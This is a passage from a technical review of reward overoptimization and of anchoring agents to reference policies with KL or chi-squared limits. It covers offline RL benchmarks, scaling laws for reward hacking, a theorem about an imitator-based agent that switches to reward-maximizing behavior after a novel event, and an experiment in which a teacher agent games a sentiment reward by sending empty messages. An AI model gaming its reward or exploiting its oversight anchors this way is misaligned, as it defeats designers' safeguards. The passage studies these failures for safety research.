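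Averaged over 15 datasets for the simulated bodies, SAC scored 9.0, cloning 49.6 and MCQ 79.2. SAC scored below 2 on ten of the datasets. The best anchor strength also depends on the quality of the data, as the half-cheetah scores show.

| Half-cheetah data | Cloning | SAC (no anchor) | MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2 | 29.7 | 28.5 |
| Medium | 43.2 | 55.2 | 64.3 |
| Medium-expert | 44.0 | 28.4 | 87.5 |
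| Expert | 91.8 | −0.8 | 96.2 |

Staying close to the reference has no benefit when the data is random, and an agent trained on expert data can gain little by leaving it. SAC's score on the medium data is also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 27.8 over four runs, compared with 0.2 for MCQ.

Like other standard D4RL results, these scores don't show whether the prediction holds when the reward is wrong. When λ is small, MCQ's value estimates collapse and it doesn't turn into cloning, so the poor scores at that end of the sweep come partly from failed learning rather than from caution.

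### Choosing a strength without the true reward

MCQ's experimenters tuned λ for each dataset, and this is common. Researchers train policies with many settings, run them all in the simulator, and publish the best score. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, ask what happens when only a few policies can be tried. If the N trained policies have true returns V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ … ≤ V_N, and the designer tries B of them at random and keeps the best, the expected return is

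Σ Vᵢ · [(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B].

This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole policies, using the true reward to pick the best one. The table gives expected returns for a hopper task, calculated from another group's published runs.

| Method | One policy tried | Two | Three | All settings | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,832 | 30 |
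| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 2,062 | 12 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,668 | 12 |

Reporting only the best scores would put CQL far ahead, but a designer who could try at most four policies would do better with cloning. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also trained cloning, CQL and TD3+BC on energy management, stock trading and industrial control, with the same number of settings for each method. Cloning was again competitive when few policies could be tried.

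Safety applications are harder still, because the designers may not be able to measure the true reward. They cannot select by proxy reward instead, because loosening a constraint never lowers the highest proxy reward an agent can reach, so this would favor the weakest anchor. Even with a reliable measure of true reward, a few trials would usually miss a rare disaster. If a policy causes a disaster in one of every thousand episodes, designers need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov caution that their measure is of limited use where risk matters, since it reflects only the best result.

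They also compared ways of selecting a policy from the data alone. One estimates each policy's return from the recorded rewards, so it would repeat any errors in them. Another picks the policy whose actions are closest to the recorded ones. This often worked reasonably well and is unaffected by errors in the reward, but it favors the tightest anchor, while selecting by the proxy favors the loosest. No method was consistently best, and picking at random sometimes worked as well as any of them.

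An alternative is a method that needs no tuning. Quantile Q-Learning, by Gao and colleagues, sets the temperature of a weighted-imitation policy automatically. An earlier method, XQL, needed a different temperature for each dataset, and its scores dropped notably in some cases when one setting had to serve a whole group of tasks. Quantile Q-Learning estimates the temperature in each state as

(V₈₃ − V₆₃) / 0.577,

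where V₆₃ and V₈₃ are roughly the 63rd and 83rd percentiles of the estimated action values. The formula comes from an assumption that the errors in these values follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random quantities. With this rule and the same settings everywhere, the method matched or beat most competitors that had separate tuning for each dataset.

However, the rule measures how widely estimated values vary, not how wrong the reward is. If a glitch gives one rare action an enormous value, the two percentiles and the temperature barely change, so the action gets an enormous weight. A fixed setting can also fail without such a glitch. On the half-cheetah task with safety constraints, where no method matched the recorded behavior, Quantile Q-Learning scored 60.3 and cloning scored 70.2.

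### The curve in language models

Language models provide a more direct test, because their reward is often a learned model of human preferences and is known to be imperfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve with models from the GPT-3 family. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to define the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against these proxies with either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

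The true reward rose and then fell under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model, and β is unrelated to the reference policy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N sampling and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence with best-of-N sampling and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

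Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same amount of optimization, so a KL budget that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

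Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the initial model, and acted only like stopping training early. This is the most awkward finding for anchored agents, because it suggests that a KL penalty is useful only if designers know where to stop. They caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fit the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

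### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate a looser anchor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much looser. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designers have M comparisons, and any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. A policy with a KL budget of K can then gain at most

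σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on K is the KL bound from earlier, applied to a normally distributed reward. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant. The designers know nothing about the rest, and the best of 2pM normal draws is unlikely to be much more than σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above average.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ.

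They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. These experiments measured the height of the peak, while the rule for setting the budget comes from the theory.

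The theory also doesn't predict that the true reward will eventually fall as the budget grows. An ideal learner would treat every answer outside the comparisons as average, so a larger budget would bring no further gain but do no harm. Real reward models extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, and the true reward presumably falls because some of their estimates are too high. More importantly, the judge in these experiments is always right. If the people making the comparisons shared a mistaken preference, designers following the rule would still loosen the anchor as the data grew.

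### Anchors that tolerate a wrong setting

If designers cannot find the best strength, they need an anchor that works over a wide range of strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several anchors in five environments with deliberately flawed proxies. Each anchor penalizes the policy for differing from the reference, either in the actions it chooses or, as in their theorem, in how often it visits states and actions. Their agents learned by trial and error, so missing data cannot explain the losses in true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

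| Environment | Reference | No anchor | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

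For the chatbot, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. These results are the best evidence for prediction (c) under a wrong reward. Every unanchored agent did worse than the reference, and the agents anchored by visits did better than it in all four environments where they were tested. Anchoring on action probabilities brought no real improvement in the pandemic or insulin pump environments. But each score is for the anchor strength that gave the highest true reward, so the selection problem remains.

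Their theorem offers a partial solution. It suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. No policy can gain more than σ√χ² in proxy reward, so at λ = σ the agent has no reason to leave the reference. A correlation of 0.5 calls for 87% of that strength, 0.9 for 44%, and 0.99 for 14%. Designers can estimate r by having people judge a sample of the reference's behavior, without ever running the new policy, though the sample may miss a rare disaster. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried strengths from σ down to a hundredth of σ or less. Chi-squared anchors and anchors on visits seemed to work over a wider range than the alternatives.

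*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the chi-squared divergence is more forgiving than KL. Its method, χPO, trains a language model on comparisons between answers from the reference, using a penalty that combines the two divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has strength τ, the best policy's density ratio is at most about 1 + R/τ. With a KL penalty alone, it can reach about exp(R/τ). At τ = R/10, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

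They illustrate the difference with four answers. The reference gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one almost all the rest of the time. The other two answers are rare, each with probability 1/(2n), and one is worth 1 and the other 0. The comparisons may well include neither, so the reward model can easily rank these two in the wrong order. For n = 1,000, their formulas give these results.

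| Strength τ | KL: chance of the bad rare answer | KL: true reward | χPO: chance of the bad rare answer | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.37 | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 | 25% | 0.38 |

Imitation earns 0.25, and χPO beats it at every strength in the table. A well-chosen KL penalty does nearly as well as χPO here, but a KL penalty a third as strong does very badly. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no KL strength works.

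Their general bound has the shape of the rise-and-fall curve. Compared with any policy whose average density ratio is C, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

√(C/n) + τC + 1/(τn),

leaving aside constants and logarithms. The second term is the loss from anchoring too tightly, and the third is the loss from trusting the reward model too much. The best strength is τ = 1/√(Cn), so four times as much data justifies an anchor half as strong. Designers who don't know C can use 1/√n and accept a somewhat worse guarantee. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best strength from data, since it depends on quantities that nobody can observe.

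Best-of-N sampling has a similar problem with N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases its shortfall is at least about 0.17 · ε√N, where ε is the typical error of the reward model on the reference's answers. The cap on the density ratio makes the harm grow more slowly, but designers still have to choose N.

### KL anchors in current training

Several methods published since 2025 for training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty that Cohen and colleagues described as standard. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open system, has no penalty in its objective for moving away from the original model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) lists this omission among DAPO's changes to an earlier method. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long chains of reasoning, follows DAPO in removing the penalty. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive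 Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO for all of its reinforcement learning, also without a KL term. These papers don't establish what the largest developers do with their own models.

DAPO limits how fast the model changes. Its objective stops rewarding increases in a word's probability once it has risen by a factor of about 1.28 from its value under the most recent version of the model. This does not anchor the model to a trusted reference, because the starting point moves with every update, and twenty increases of that size would multiply the probability by about 139. The limit may still reduce overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton noticed that a similar limit in their training seemed to do so more than an explicit KL penalty did, but they did not know why.

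Some researchers are bringing anchors back for reasons other than guarding against a wrong reward. *The Choice of Divergence* penalizes divergence from the original model to keep the trained model's answers varied.

DAPO rewards a model for matching a known answer, and this reward is less prone to error than a learned model of human preferences. If the proxy is nearly perfect, the weakest anchor works best, so dropping the penalty is consistent with prediction (c). The case for dropping it is weaker for code, where the reward usually depends on passing tests. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, and without an anchor, nothing in the objective favors programs like those a person would write.

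## Does the protection survive when the reference is learned?

Designers who do keep an anchor rarely have direct access to the policy they trust. For example, they may trust a group of people but not know how likely those people are to take each action. Instead, they fit a model to samples of behavior and keep the agent close to that model. Prediction (d) is that such a model is good enough.

### Close to the model, far from the trusted policy

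An agent that copies its model exactly can still have an infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy (see the case for prediction (d)). Cohen and colleagues use coins to show that this can happen even when the model fits well. Suppose the trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads, while the model and the agent are coins that land heads once in 200 tosses. Imitation learning tries to minimize the trusted policy's divergence from the model, which is only 0.005 nats here. But the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the model and the agent landed heads only once in a million tosses.

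*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that designers can use demonstrations to estimate the expert's divergence from the agent, but not the agent's divergence from the expert, which is the quantity they would need to measure to avoid this problem. Demonstrations record what the expert did, but not how likely the expert would have been to do what the agent does.

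Suppose the trusted policy never causes a certain disaster, and its divergence from the learned model over a whole episode is κ nats. The model then causes the disaster with probability at most 1 − exp(−κ), which is roughly κ when κ is small. If κ is 0.01, the limit is about 1%. With the model as its reference, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole episodes could raise a 1% chance to 10%, and an agent with a KL budget of one nat could raise it to about 36%. These limits are not reassuring for long tasks, because a divergence of 0.01 nats over a whole episode would already be a very good fit. The model's actual chance of disaster may be far below the limit, but a good overall fit doesn't establish that.

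### Why more data may not help

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, the gap closes extremely slowly as the imitator is trained on more data from the trusted policy. Their imitator uses *Solomonoff induction*, a form of prediction that covers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the model's program in bits. It then updates these weights on the actions that trusted people took.

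Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that computes x. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that models the demonstrator. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
2. The variant is longer by at most Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(target) + d bits. Here U is the agent's reward function, the target encodes how much reward to aim for, and d is a constant for the code that does the searching.
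3. The variant's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far, and no amount of past data can favor one over the other.
5. The same holds for every program. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy at least a share 2^(−Δ) of its total probability.

This policy's density ratio to the imitator is at most 2^Δ, so its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. The agent can also imitate people until E happens, which uses none of its budget, and then use all of it afterward.

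The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data only means that more of the simple events have already happened, so E has to be more complicated. But simple new events never run out, because the arrival of time step T is an event, and some very large values of T, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

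The theorem shows that the safe budget barely grows with data, but not that it is small. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, about the length of code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but they don't put a number on Δ. If Δ were 1,000 bits, adopting the policy outright could take up to 693 nats. Even with a budget of 20 nats, the agent could gamble by adopting the policy about 3% of the time and imitating otherwise, because the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the two policies' divergences. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole courses of action would be much safer if the imitator gave the policy a probability close to 2^(−1000), since it could multiply that probability by at most 10. However, 2^(−Δ) is only a lower limit, and the actual probability could be higher.

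The argument also assumes that nearly maximal reward is dangerous and that the agent is capable enough to work out how to get it. Solomonoff induction is not computable, so whether trained networks behave similarly is an empirical question.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. Total variation distance counts a given shift in probability the same wherever it goes, so the agent shifts as much as it can to those actions, however rarely the reference takes them. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions the reference never takes, because they would make the divergence infinite.

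### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in the base version of Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Mixtral also served as the reference for the teacher.

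They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty on each token (a word or part of a word), but it didn't work well. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the limit into the agent's network, which decides how much of a fixed KL budget to use at each token. The budget was 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

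With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to draw an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty messages leave room for many more replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them because they had become the pattern of the conversation, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not produce complete silence, but it used nearly all of its budget moving in that direction.

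GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimized teacher won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

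By this measure, both anchored agents were much worse than their reference. This could be ordinary overoptimization, which can happen even with a perfect reference. To test whether the learned reference was responsible, Cohen and colleagues estimate how rare the behavior is among real teachers. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that its reference does in only one of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. They find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data. This conclusion depends on their judgment about real teachers, since nobody can directly measure the agent's divergence from those people.

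They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the divergence per token, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because a larger part of each conversation came after the switch to silence. Designers should therefore track the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token.

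There were only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. This is reasonable if the question is what a strong optimizer does, but it means the 10-nat results describe only the runs where optimization succeeded.

Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate the theorem, because both Mixtral and the training process are too weak. The theorem's dangerous policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward, whereas silence in the experiment is simple for unrelated reasons and happens to score well. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, which is that a predictive model gives too much probability to simple behavior that its demonstrators would hardly ever show, and that an optimizer can find that behavior and adopt it consistently with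 little penalty.

### A reference that is too confident

A learned reference can also fail by being too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that start with a few expert demonstrations and then learn by trial, with a KL penalty for departing from a model of the expert. The usual model is a network that outputs a mean action and a variance for each state. Near the demonstrations, the variance reflects how much the expert's actions vary. Away from them, it collapsed toward zero, so the network's predictions were most confident where it had the least data. The variance should have grown there to reflect uncertainty about what the expert would do.

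If the agent's actions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference's have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the KL divergence for a single action dimension is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

When the means are 0.5 apart, the term that compares them is 0.5 nats at σ₀ = 0.5 but 1,250 nats at σ₀ = 0.01. The gradients that train the agent also grow as 1/σ₀². The penalty then overwhelms the reward and pulls the agent toward whatever mean the network outputs in an unfamiliar state.

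Rudner and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing only the reference's variance while keeping its mean actions fixed. Those mean actions were good enough for 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded and the agent's returns stalled or collapsed, and at still lower values the calculation overflowed. Common remedies did not help much. Regularizing the network did not stop the variance from collapsing, and combining several networks did not fully prevent it. Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty and gradients from exploding but still keeps the agent close to the reference's poor guesses.

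Their solution was a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In one test, a simulated hand had to open a door, and every reference had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. Agents trained with variances from standard neural-network methods succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse, while those trained with variances from the Gaussian process succeeded nearly every time. With 15,000 data points, each round of training took about 47 seconds with the Gaussian process instead of 12.

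This solution has a drawback for mild optimization. The Gaussian process improves learning because it relaxes the anchor in unfamiliar states and lets the agent explore there. Designers want this if the reward is right, but if it is wrong, they need the anchor most in those states. Cohen and colleagues' theorem describes an agent that exploits this kind of permissiveness. An overconfident reference still restricts the agent, although it may restrict it to actions that no expert would take. Rudner and colleagues used only correct rewards, so their results don't show whether a permissive or an overconfident reference does more harm when the reward is wrong.

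### Doing without a model of the reference

Some offline methods avoid the problem by working directly from the recorded actions, without estimating the reference's probabilities. These include IQL, methods with neighborhood constraints, and AWAC, a relative of AWR. Rudner and colleagues found AWAC much stronger than most alternatives at opening the door, but it was less stable than their own method and needed four times as much experience to reach a 90% success rate.

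These methods have one safety advantage. In weighted imitation, the reward only determines how much each recorded action counts. The optimizer never searches a model of the demonstrator for unlikely actions with high scores, so it cannot amplify the model's mistakes as the silent teacher did. Best-of-N sampling does search such a model, but amplifies a mistake by at most a factor of N.

The final policy is still a network, and it has to act in states that are not in the data. Its behavior in those states depends on how the network generalizes, and the method does not bound how far that behavior can be from the demonstrator's. Avoiding a model of the reference removes one way for the optimizer to exploit errors, but the policy can still make errors in those states.

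### Can a reference be too accurate?

A quantilizer needs a reference that sometimes does better than usual, so a very accurate model of one person may leave it with too little to choose from. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to one plan, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose that plan at least 99% of the time, even if every alternative scores higher. If the model is less accurate, the added variation may come more from the learning algorithm's mistakes than from anything the person might have done.

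One reply is that people often fail to choose a plan simply because it didn't occur to them. Designers could therefore vary the circumstances and ask the model what the person would do in each case. They could list the options in a different order, make the room slightly warmer, or suppose that the person had just thought of some random word. The resulting range of choices would be the reference. But some variations change which choice is right. A person deciding whether to wear a jacket should respond to the temperature, so a reference built from the wrong temperatures would include bad decisions. Designers would probably need different variations for different kinds of task.

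Another option is to model many people at once. This gives the quantilizer more actions to choose from, but it also includes the actions of the least careful person in the group, and those may score best on a flawed proxy.

### An imitator that asks for help

Learned references are often good enough for benchmark performance, as the gains from best-of-N sampling showed. They support prediction (d) much less well when used to protect against a wrong reward, at least with a KL budget as the anchor. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual model with a *pessimistic imitator*, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

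The imitator starts with a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights on the demonstrator's actions. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it kept gives it. When these models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

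Here is an invented example with three top models of the hopper's demonstrator.

| Gait | Model A (weight 50%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (20%) | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk hop | 70% | 60% | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Shuffle | 30% | 35% | 35% | 32.5% | 30% |
| Violent leap | 0% | 5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, which leaves a 1.5% chance of a leap for an optimizer to exploit. The pessimistic imitator leaps only if every top model assigns some probability to the demonstrator leaping.

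If the true demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger density ratio, so an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Any agent within the KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. A cap on the density ratio carries over in the same way, so Taylor's bound would hold relative to the demonstrator instead of the imitator for the actions that a quantilizer chooses itself.

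If w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, the chance that it stays among the top models forever is at least 1 − α/w. Designers who set α to a thousandth of w would thus have a 99.9% guarantee. They also need to know how often the imitator will ask for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

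A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum is finite, so requests must eventually become rare. But with two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which would allow the imitator to make requests a tenth of the time for more than 10¹⁸ steps.

Results in practice may be much better than this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if they see strong evidence that someone else is choosing. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's bound for this case is around 10⁵⁰. The example is favorable because the true demonstrator was among the candidates and its behavior followed a simple formula.

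They also prove that events the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause stay unlikely under the imitator. The upper bound on the imitator's probability of causing an event is zero if the demonstrator would never cause it. For rare events, the bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability, so it can be uninformative for a disaster that the demonstrator has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing.

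The main difficulty is that both guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the candidates, and no computer model of a person is exact. Designers must also estimate w to choose α, and somebody must be available to answer. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Rudner and colleagues' experiments support this caution. The combined variance of their ensembles, which includes disagreement between the networks, could still collapse away from the data. An imitator that asks for help only when its networks disagree would then act without asking in the states where it should ask.

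### Attempts at a practical version

The closest practical relative is a method for generating text or images from several models, some of which may be malicious. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output, and accepts it with probability

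(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k).

The algorithm abstains after R failed attempts. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance across the s safest models, whatever counts as unsafe. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule. A quantilizer could use the resulting distribution as its reference, and the combined factor would be R/q.

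Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with R = 1 and never with R = 4. They call this a sanity check, since the malicious source was easy to tell apart by its probabilities. Even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, in which case the algorithm would abstain almost every time. It is better suited to short answers with few alternatives, such as yes or no.

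Other methods use rules for when to ask for help that are easier to compute. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone if the current state is close to one where it has already asked, and otherwise asks a mentor. This requires a distance measure that places states far apart if they differ in dangerous ways. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent hands control to a known safe policy whenever its worst-case estimate of future costs exceeds a budget. That works only if the designers can specify the costs, and mild optimization is meant for cases where they cannot.

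Some recent work applies pessimism to the reward instead. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models on human comparisons and uses the lowest reward that any of them implies. This addresses flaws in the proxy reward, whereas a KL limit restricts the damage from those flaws without repairing them (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). But the pessimistic method still penalizes divergence from an ordinary reference model, so it doesn't make that model more trustworthy.

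*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the most direct successor to the pessimistic imitator, removes the anchor almost entirely. It describes an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, and in the long run it does at least about as well as its best mentor.

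The simple unprecedented events that defeat a Bayesian imitator now trigger a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent is never the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant. Each extra bit of complexity therefore doubles the required L. Their limit on how often the agent yields for safety grows in proportion to L. With L at about a million, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of 2^(−100) on the true environment, the limit is about seven billion steps. As with the pessimistic imitator, the actual number of steps could be far smaller.

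This agent, too, cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. It avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. They also point out that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop the successor.

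## Do benchmark results carry over to more capable agents?

Most of the results so far come from simulated robots, small games and language models on narrow tasks. To apply them to mild optimization in more capable agents, we need an argument with several steps:

1. An agent with too little data and an agent with a wrong reward make the same kind of mistake, which is to act on a number that overstates what an action is worth.
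2. Holding the agent close to a reference policy limits this mistake, whatever its cause.
3. On benchmarks, agents held close to their data usually do better than the data and seldom do much worse.
4. Far more capable agents, in far more complicated settings, would fare the same way.

If all of this is true, an anchored agent should be useful and fairly safe even when its reward is wrong. The claim about benchmarks is mostly sound, although experimenters usually tuned their methods with the true reward and got mixed results with wrong rewards. The rest of the argument is more doubtful.

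### One kind of mistake

Both agents maximize Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π), where J(π) is a policy's true return and e(π) is either extrapolation error or hidden cost. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy reward for some state and action far exceeds the true reward. This definition describes extrapolation error equally well if estimated and true values replace the proxy and true rewards.

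*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains when the harm from such an error is limited. If e(π) is between −ε and ε for every policy the agent could choose, the policy with the highest Ĵ has a true return within 2ε of the best possible. The agent loses at most ε by overrating the policy it picks and at most ε by underrating the best one. This bound holds regardless of where the error comes from. But designers usually know only that the error is small on the examples they tested, and optimization may lead to policies where it is much larger. An anchor helps in both cases if it rules those policies out.

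In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) treat the two problems as one, which they call *proxy hacking*. Their main example is an agent that trains in a learned simulator and exploits the simulator's mistakes. They propose a game in which an adversary looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the simulator then learns to close the gap. They prove that the adversary's search is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. A good planner can therefore combine many small errors into a large one. In their experiments, this training reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most.

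This is good evidence that the two mistakes have the same form. However, the remedy Dann and colleagues propose relies on comparisons with the real world. Designers can improve a simulator by collecting more real transitions. To correct a wrong reward in this way, they would need to know the true reward of the policies the adversary finds, and mild optimization is meant for cases where they don't know it.

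### Errors that more data does not remove

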